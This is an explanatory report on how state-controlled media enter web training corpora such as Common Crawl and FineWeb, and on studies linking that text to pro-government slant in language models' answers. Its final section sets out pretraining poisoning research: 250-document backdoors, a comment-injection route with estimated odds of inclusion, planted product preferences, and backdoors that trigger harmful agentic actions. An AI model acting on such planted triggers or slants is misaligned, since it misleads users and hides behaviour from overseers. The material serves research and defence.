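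Publishers have continued to withdraw from Common Crawl. CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 that were opting out in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Press Gazette examined 50 leading news websites and found that only nine still allowed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers a broader group of about 500 publishers. It shows that 41.3% block CCBot, more than block any other AI crawler, and that half block no AI crawlers. It is unclear whether the October 2026 training opt-out will add to these losses, because Cooper does not name Common Crawl among its backers in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026).

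The share of news sites that block AI crawlers also varies by country. In May 2026, 30.4% of 263 South African news sites blocked an AI crawler, more than four times the rate in Brazil, according to Daily Maverick. Most of the blocking sites in South Africa belonged to large publishers. Smaller outlets and those in local languages mostly remained open to crawlers, so they may still provide some competition for state media in training data.

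Older journalism remains in Common Crawl's archive. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News Media Alliance complains that the organisation has kept members' articles that it collected before they opted out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, comes from pages that sites now bar CCBot from crawling. A developer who combines every crawl since 2013, as many do, therefore gets a more balanced mix than the 93% figure suggests. According to WorldStateMedia's country totals, controlled outlets supplied a little under 60% of English state media pages over the whole period.

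Old articles can't describe new events, so on a war or an election in 2025, a corpus built from Common Crawl will contain plenty of text from state-controlled outlets and very little from independent public broadcasters. Wikipedia, private newspapers that still allow crawlers, and other sites fill some of the gap. How much is unknown, because Li and colleagues measured state media as a share of all web pages, not of news.

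### Languages and subjects with little other text

State media supply a much larger share of the text in languages with few web pages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. The Uyghur share is high because the corpus has little other Uyghur text. Only 166,000 of its pages are in Uyghur, about 30,000 of them from state media, while 636 million are in Chinese.

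The Uyghur and Belarusian figures include outlets of every grade and some with no grade, so they don't measure propaganda, though people often quote them as if they did. Outlets that Li and colleagues could label as controlled account for 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur and 59.9% of those in Belarusian, which means they supply at least about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 5% of all Belarusian pages. Some of the Uyghur pages may come from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that the 2025 grades also count as controlled, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure Beijing's influence alone.

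A high share of state media can also be a good sign. The share is 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and 6.8% in Māori, and all of it comes from independent public broadcasters. For a small language, a public broadcaster may be one of the few organisations that publishes well-edited text every day. In Serbian written in Latin script, the share is 7.0%, but nearly all of it comes from state-controlled outlets.

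Russian state media have about 50 times as many English pages in the dataset as Ukrainian state media. To see how this affects coverage, Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from a subset of both countries' state-controlled outlets and sorted them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained statements only from Russian outlets. On most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the statements. Where both sides covered the same event, Russian outlets described Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets said that Russia had annexed it.

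The comparison leaves out Reuters, the BBC, Wikipedia and everyone else who has written about Crimea, so Russian outlets certainly don't supply 95% of a model's training text on the subject. Less popular subjects may have few such other sources. State-controlled text averaging two pages in a thousand overall could still make up nearly all the text on a narrow topic, and nobody has yet identified those topics across a full corpus.

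### Has any particular model trained on it?

Finding a page in Common Crawl shows only that a model could have trained on it, because developers apply their own filters and companies such as Meta build their corpora differently from FineWeb. To look for evidence that a model had trained on such pages, DFRLab ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released without post-training. Such models suit these tests because they simply continue the text they are given.

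The investigators gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article promoting the Kremlin's false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl captured that article at least 17 times in 2023.

However, the model didn't reproduce any of the text they tried from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation known for imitating news outlets, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites in 2023.

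The articles on Glassbridge, the group of pro-Beijing sites, were missing from the archived copies that DFRLab checked. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the visitor's browser, and CCBot saves the raw page code without running it. Press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one of them, in which China's state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War.

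A near-verbatim continuation of a long article is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, but it doesn't show where the text came from. Other sites may have copied the RT article, and the CGTN release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama's training data could have included the release without including any Glassbridge page.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and are much more likely to memorise text that appears in it many times. DFRLab takes the Doppelganger result as a sign that Meta's corpus did not include the pages. That may be right, but if Common Crawl captured each page only once or twice, Llama could have been trained on all 10,000 and still have failed to reproduce them. It could also have learned their general claims, which this kind of test doesn't detect.

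Researchers have not yet tested whether models learned from the Pravda network's articles. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of them. A test would need a newer model, and the developers of the most capable ones seldom release a version without post-training. DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence supports a version of that claim for RT, since at least one widely used model learned a false RT story well enough to repeat it. The evidence so far on Pravda shows only that its articles are in the archive.

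Common Crawl is also a poor guide to the training data of the leading commercial models because some publishers that refuse most crawlers have licensing agreements with one company. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others. OpenAI may therefore train on independent journalism that is missing from Common Crawl, while a university or small company that depends on Common Crawl gets text from state-controlled outlets but not that journalism.

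## Does state-controlled text in training data change what models say?

State-controlled text probably makes some models more favourable to the governments behind it, mainly when people ask in a language in which one government dominates the available writing. The best evidence comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). Only OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain ChatGPT and Claude without the state's text and compare the results, so the researchers tested each step separately, from the presence of Chinese state text in a corpus to the answers commercial models give. They acknowledge that every step has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data fits all six results best.

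### Official wording in Chinese training data

In the first study, researchers looked for what they call state-coordinated media, meaning text that the Chinese state scripted or selected. They had two collections of it. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier analysis had traced to central government scripts. Some of these articles ran in commercial newspapers as well as the party press. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

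They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they scored the overlap in five-word sequences from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. A page containing a copied passage can score low because web pages often carry advertisements and other articles around the passage. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

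About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. For pages about football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a university summary of the research, says that state-scripted news appeared 41 times as often as Chinese Wikipedia. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the researchers identified the state text by its wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they also matched Wikipedia articles by wording, the ratio fell to about 12.

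Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. The researchers think the matches arise mainly because standard official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet, and less often because sites reprint articles directly. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who searched by web address, found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese text in FineWeb2. A match also isn't necessarily propaganda, since a company website that repeats enough official phrasing would count.

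### Can commercial models complete the phrases?

The second study used memorisation tests to check whether five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had trained on such text. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced a close copy of the rest. Each model did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The rates for common phrases from ordinary web pages, such as copyright notices, were similar or lower.

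Political slogans can be so formulaic that a fluent model might finish them without having seen them. To test this, the researchers counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of Chinese web pages. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases and 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The models also continued some three-sentence passages picked at random from widely printed scripted articles, which is even harder to do by guessing.

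These models therefore very likely trained on the state's wording. They may have learned it from the many private websites that repeat it, without training on any pages from state outlets.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changed the training data and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three Chinese collections:

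- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated text

They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English. For 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, GPT-4o compared each new version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new version about half the time.

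After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they came to no more than about 3.3 million tokens. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table paraphrases the versions' answers to one question after ten times as much training.

| Extra training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
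|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative because the researchers matched the articles, so the difference probably comes from the script itself, not from the language or the broad subject. But ordinary Chinese pages also had some effect, so a model that is friendlier to Beijing in Chinese didn't necessarily learn that from propaganda.

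One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the experiment doesn't resemble commercial training, where propaganda is a small fraction of the Chinese text and sits among neutral and critical writing. This limitation is serious because Llama 2's training had included little other Chinese to offset the new text, which was added late, when examples tend to have a stronger effect. Waight and colleagues accept this and say the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism. They got the same pattern from a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that developers could reduce it by doing more post-training in the languages concerned. Controlled poisoning experiments, which mix planted text into an ordinary corpus, are a better guide to how much text it takes to change a model's output.

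The effect also varied with the language of the question. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese changed answers most in Chinese, including the traditional script, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These languages share some written tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed less. If commercial models learned from state text in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

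### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study found this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator or whether China's National People's Congress is a rubber stamp. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, which hid the language of the original question. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more positive about the subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for the 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries.

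The researchers repeated the test on a larger set of questions and four models, with AI models as judges. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. The judge chose the Chinese answer about China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. Using human ratings to correct for the AI judges' mistakes barely changed these estimates.

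Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, though not consistently to Britain or the United States. Chinese state media might produce that pattern because it often defends other authoritarian governments, while national pride among Chinese writers wouldn't obviously do so.

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much, so a slight difference in tone counts the same as a reversal. They also don't show which answer was more accurate, since the Chinese answer might be too generous, the English one too harsh, or both.

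State scripts are also only one of several possible causes:

- **Ordinary opinion.** People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China's institutions than people who write in English, even when nobody tells them what to write.
- **Censorship.** The Chinese government removes criticism from the web as well as publishing praise. A corpus can therefore lean towards Beijing because of what is missing, and deleting state articles from it wouldn't bring the criticism back.
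- **Post-training.** Developers may do more of it in English, which would leave more of what a model absorbed in pretraining visible in Chinese.

The Llama experiment makes it likely that scripted text contributes to the gap, but it can't show how much of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude comes from scripts. The same referee called the gap unsurprising, since models are known to inherit biases from their data. The researchers replied that it wasn't inevitable, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language and post-training might have evened out the difference.

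The fifth study tested whether the gap also appears with questions people actually ask. Its main source was WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The researchers took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and added 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. WildChat's users aren't a representative sample, so the result gives little indication of how often people encounter the slant, but it shows that questions don't have to be specially designed to produce it.

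In half of a sample of Chinese-language political requests from the WildChat conversations, users wanted ChatGPT to write something, usually a school essay or a document for work. Only 30% of the requests were for information or an opinion. Some of the slanted text may therefore reach readers who never used a chatbot.

### Thirty-seven other countries

China could be a special case, so the sixth study looked at 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the national language's speakers live in the country, so its media are a likely source of text in that language. The researchers asked models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

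Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, two of the four models showed little difference and the other two were somewhat more critical in the national language. That fits earlier research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage.

The pattern held when the researchers replaced the index with measures of censorship and media freedom from V-Dem, a database on democracy. It mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. In the most useful check, they asked the models about China and the United States in the same 37 languages. The pattern largely disappeared for those two countries, so the models weren't just more flattering about every country in those languages. Differences were much smaller for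 questions about named leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

This is still a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. Languages from countries with little press freedom may also have less text online or get less attention in post-training. Li and colleagues' corpus counts make Waight and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because state media supply a large share of the text in some small languages. Waight and colleagues compared the slant in each language only with measures of media freedom and control. A more direct test would compare it with the amount of state text in that language's training data.

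They also tested the idea on a subject far from propaganda, asking three models in the main languages of 59 countries when children should receive particular vaccines. Every model most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's own schedule differed, models were more likely to give the local one if the language was largely confined to that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance of giving the local schedule rose from 8% when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country to 17% when 98% did. Health ministries publish these schedules for parents and doctors, and nobody would call that manipulation. But the small percentages show that American material often outweighs official text in a national language.

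### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", and their evidence supports this. The scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and most of the articles were published before ChatGPT existed. Much of the wording spread through websites that the state doesn't run. Chinese state text in training data therefore looks like a by-product of bulk publishing, unlike the websites that Clock Tower X built for Israel with chatbots in mind.

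Whether a government meant to influence a model makes little difference to a user who gets a slanted answer. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," Brandon Stewart, the study's corresponding author, told Princeton SPIA. Intent matters more for policy, because a rule against covert influence operations wouldn't cover a government that was only publishing its own news. The researchers' main concern is that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose, because there is evidence that controlling the media at home can affect AI models built abroad.

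### Do newer models show the same slant?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, has since repeated three of its six studies on the models that were current when it came out. He reports that every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. That is very strong, but averaging many answers for each country removes much of the noise, which makes the correlation stronger than it would be for individual answers.

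The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, which shows that two years of safety work haven't removed the wording. The increase doesn't mean developers are using more state text, because larger models memorise more of everything.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and some of its English answers contained stock phrases from Chinese state media. In the original study, an AI judge rated an earlier DeepSeek model as more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. Chinese developers have to follow their government's content rules, and their models' answers can reflect deliberate choices in post-training as well as the training data, so these models are weak evidence about the effect of training data alone.

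### Where the pattern breaks down

Two studies from 2026 found that models are not always more favourable to a government in its own language, which suggests that slant does not come only from the language of the training text.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided Beijing's stock phrases. The table shows the scores for eight of the models.

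| Model | Developer's country | Passes in Chinese | Passes in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 6 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 10 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |

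Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores differ between languages in only 12. Seven of those did worse in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues would predict, and five did worse in English. Ko suggests that DeepSeek Chat's low English score reflects deliberate propaganda for foreign audiences, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The score is weak evidence for this. DeepSeek's result was the only individual difference Ko found statistically significant, but it rests on four questions that all went the same way, and four coin tosses would all match one time in eight. Some of Qwen3 Max's failures were requests that the server refused to process, which is unrelated to training data.

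GPT-5.2's perfect scores are compatible with Messing's finding that every current model leans towards Beijing in Chinese. Ko's test measures whether an answer crosses a threshold, while Messing's measures which of two answers is warmer, so a model can pass Ko's test and still show a slant on Messing's. The traditional script may also have raised the scores, because it is standard in Taiwan and the models may associate it with Taiwanese sources. Ko didn't test the simplified script used in mainland China.

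The second study is harder to reconcile with a simple link between language and slant. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One was Google's Gemma 3, and the others were versions of Gemma that different teams had trained further: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian users, and Saiga for Russian users. The researchers gave each model ten disputes about Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine's government is a "Nazi regime", and asked it to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian narrative.

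When asked for a detailed analysis in Russian, Saiga gave the documented position an average of 78%, MamayLM 77.5% and the original Gemma 70%. Lapa, one of the two Ukrainian models, gave it only 50.5%. On the "Nazi regime" question, Lapa gave it 30%, while Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian claims propaganda, while Lapa treated them as respectable historical arguments.

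Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's Russian training text included journalism that debunks these claims, while Lapa's consisted mainly of Ukrainian literature and everyday language. They didn't examine either corpus, so this is conjecture. They also argue that Saiga rejected the Russian narrative most strongly in Russian, but their method can't establish this because it scored each model against the average of all four. When Lapa's support for the documented position fell in Russian, the other three models' scores rose automatically.

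The percentages are also unreliable. Asked whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence clearly favoured the documented position, but gave that position only 35%. It gave 75% when the same question was worded more casually.

Even so, the gap between Lapa and Saiga is large, and it arose after pretraining, since both started from the same Gemma model. Later training can therefore outweigh any slant from a model's original corpus, and in a direction that is hard to guess from the model's intended users. State influence may also be weaker in Russian. Waight and colleagues expect the strongest effects where an institution publishes a great deal, uses consistent wording and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Russian has plenty of other text, and many people outside Russia write in it, including Ukrainians and exiled journalists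 who dispute the Kremlin's account. A ministry choosing a chatbot for Ukrainian schools would learn more from testing it in Ukrainian and Russian than from knowing which language its developers designed it for.

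## How much text would a deliberate attack on pretraining need?

About 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for changing what a chatbot tells all its users about a political subject. In the closest experiment, researchers added about 52 million tokens of one-sided text to a small model's corpus, and after post-training the model's preferences had shifted by less than three percentage points.

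Public debate often confuses planting a backdoor with shifting a model's beliefs. Researchers use "belief" as shorthand for a model's tendency to prefer one answer to another. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, while shifting a belief changes the answer for anyone who raises the subject, however they word it. Propagandists usually want to shift beliefs. An attacker could also try to make a model worse at everything, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this kind of damage grows with the poisoned share of the corpus.

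### Early estimates

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could change the contents of widely used datasets without access to a developer's systems. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies developers download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this alone could amount to 0.27% of the corpus behind an early Olmo model. Wikipedia matters less in newer corpora. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3, which is one reason Graf and colleagues turned to the rest of the web.

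Zhang and colleagues also tested the effects of planted text by training models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had written for the attacks. Three of their four attacks were backdoors. The fourth targeted beliefs, with text that always favoured one of two products or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. After post-training, the belief shift and two of the backdoors still had a measurable effect, but the third backdoor, meant to make the models give harmful answers, did not.

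A tenth of a percent of Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token corpus would be 5.9 billion tokens. The simplest backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish, survived at a hundredth of that rate, which would be 59 million tokens. While researchers stated the requirement as a percentage, large models seemed fairly safe because their corpora are so big.

### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) undermined that reassurance. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger models got proportionally more training text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

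The attack planted the same gibberish behaviour, so a poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced random words and symbols. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest corpus.

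The researchers then resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to test a second behaviour, switching from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs outside the planted documents, so a billion more ordinary pages won't change what the model predicts after it. By contrast, thousands of encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum arguments discuss a political question such as who Crimea belongs to, and each of them affects the predictions a propagandist is trying to change.

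This is why the result doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's politics, though people cite it as if it did. DFRLab, for example, introduces its audit of Pravda pages in Common Crawl by saying the finding shows that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" and "highly capable" models. But the poisoned models behaved normally unless someone used the trigger. They also weren't very large. The Llama model that DFRLab tested in the same audit has about 30 times as many parameters as the biggest of them.

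If the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl passed through curation at Olmo 3's average rate of one in eighty, about 500 would remain, twice the number in the experiment. We could infer almost nothing from that about how the resulting model would describe the war in Ukraine, because the pages weren't written to pair a trigger with a behaviour and the model would also be trained on all the other text about the war in its dataset.

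The figure of 250 has limits even for backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, and the switch to German slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into a corpus at all, rather than the number needed.

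### The odds of getting in

Graf and colleagues put a number on that difficulty for one route, the comments that members of the public leave on other people's web pages. They multiply three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page survives curation)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before.

- **Page has comments: 0.034.** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them.
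- **Comment is captured: 0.719.** They replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, then ran the software that extracts readable text. It kept the planted comment about 72% of the time.
- **Page survives curation: 0.055.** They put the extracted pages through Olmo 3's published filters. The crude rules passed 28.8%, the English filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left.

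The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To end up with 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, so most attempts would fail immediately.

The estimate could be too low or too high, but most of the omissions make the attack look easier than it is. The first factor counts every page that shows comments, but in a larger sample only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. An attacker restricted to those would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so their figure also doesn't account for spam filters and moderators. It also assumes that a crawler saves the page after the comment goes up and before anyone removes it.

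Graf and colleagues take the target of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, but the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of planted text matters as well as the number of documents, matching the original 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts. Neither study tested such short texts as backdoors, so the true requirement could be anywhere between 250 and 8,400 surviving comments.

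A government with its own news sites can skip the first step because it controls what they publish, but its text still has to be crawled and survive curation. Comments would mainly be useful to an attacker who wanted text to appear under another publisher's name. A developer that blocked every known state outlet could still collect a comment planted on a local newspaper's site.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish planted to create a backdoor, but claims that one company was better than another survived in about two-thirds of documents.

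### What planted opinions did to models

The same researchers tested how such opinions affect a model by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted short texts that favoured Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna, one pair at a time. Using questions the models hadn't seen, they measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the models trained without the planted texts came close to that.

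The table shows how far the planted text moved the largest model from its clean counterpart.

| Planted share of corpus | Approximate tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before post-training, the largest dose raised the model's preference for the promoted company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After post-training, only 2.6 of those 19 points remained. The remaining effect doesn't grow with the dose, and the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so some of it may be noise.

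The post-training used ordinary chat and safety examples for the model to imitate and wasn't designed to remove the bias. This kind of training is the first of the three post-training methods used for Olmo 3. The larger models lost more of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

These results come from planted text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The researchers also tested the text without speaker labels, which is closer to how people write on the web. That version moved the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training, but the effect disappeared afterwards. This is mildly reassuring about propaganda, because news articles resemble the unlabeled text more than a chat transcript.

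The figures from before post-training are less reassuring. When the percentages are converted into tokens, the absolute amount of text seems to have mattered more than its share, much as it did for backdoors. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 moved a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, even though their share of its corpus was only a tenth as large. A likely explanation is that ordinary web text seldom covers whether Citroën or Renault is better on rural roads, so little of it contradicted the planted text.

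Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when the training data also contains true statements that contradict the false ones. They continued the pretraining of existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a mix of true and false statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were false.

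This is a severe test, because the extra training consisted only of these statements and came after ordinary pretraining. (The scripted news in the Llama experiment had a similar advantage.) The exact percentages therefore won't carry over to a normal corpus, but the result suggests that a propagandist's chances depend heavily on what share of the text on a question they can supply. They would have to outweigh a vast amount of writing in many languages about the annexation of Crimea, whereas a few dozen articles might be most of what exists about an obscure regional official's record.

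State-controlled outlets already supply 0.18% of the pages in a recent English web crawl, more than the largest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiment. But their output covers thousands of subjects, whereas every text planted in a given model's training data was about the same two companies. The researchers also used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose the largest model must have been trained on each text roughly 26,000 times. A government could approach that concentration only on a subject it cared about a great deal, and removing duplicates would probably reduce the repetition.

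### Would it work on the largest models?

The experiments were much smaller than the training runs for the models most people use. Souly and colleagues' largest run used 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of Olmo 3's corpus. If the number of documents needed stays constant, 250 would be enough for a corpus of any size, but nobody has published a test on a corpus as large as Olmo 3's.

More recent work suggests that the number depends on the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor causing a harmful action survived clean post-training and grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 planted documents, however, it worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, making it far less reliable than the gibberish backdoor, which used a tenth as many. The figure of 250 documents is therefore best read as the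 number needed for one very simple backdoor before post-training.

Model size seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. In larger models, Hu and colleagues' backdoor was more persistent, while Graf and colleagues' planted opinions faded more. Post-training may explain the difference. It includes many examples of balanced answers, which would weaken a preference for Boeing, but none containing a secret trigger, so it would do little to remove a backdoor. The evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues found belief shifts that outlasted post-training in models several times larger than Graf and colleagues' largest. The two studies also used different planted texts and post-training data, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.

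Commercial developers do much more post-training than any of these researchers could afford, which should weaken planted opinions further. Yet the slant towards Beijing that Waight and colleagues measured in ChatGPT and Claude suggests that some patterns from pretraining survive. Text resembling Chinese state media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents they searched, about 16 times the largest share in the planted-opinion experiment, and it had built up over a decade. A covert campaign would struggle to match that, which suggests that long-term publishing is a better way to influence a model's general outlook.

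Developers could settle much of this question by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and seeing which ones survive, a test Zhang and colleagues suggest. They would need to test more than exact copies of known attacks. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught models secret responses that never appeared in the training text, using less than 0.005% of the tokens.

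### Why smaller languages are more exposed

Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that has little of it. In FineWeb2, 0.1% of a language's pages would be 166 pages for Uyghur and 636,000 for Chinese. One person could write 166 pages in a few months, or generate them with a chatbot in an afternoon.

This advantage applies mainly to beliefs. If a backdoor needs the same number of documents regardless of corpus size, an attacker gains little from targeting a small corpus. A belief is easier to shift when few other pages discuss the subject, and small languages have many more such subjects. DFRLab expects Pravda's influence to be clearer outside English for much the same reason, but has not measured this.

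Post-training may also protect these languages less, because few developers are likely to produce thousands of good example answers in Uyghur or Belarusian.

None of the planted-text experiments used a small language, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. The 0.13% estimate doesn't apply to small languages, because it comes from a pipeline that keeps only English text. A multilingual pipeline will have different filters, and the web in a small language may have fewer pages that accept comments.

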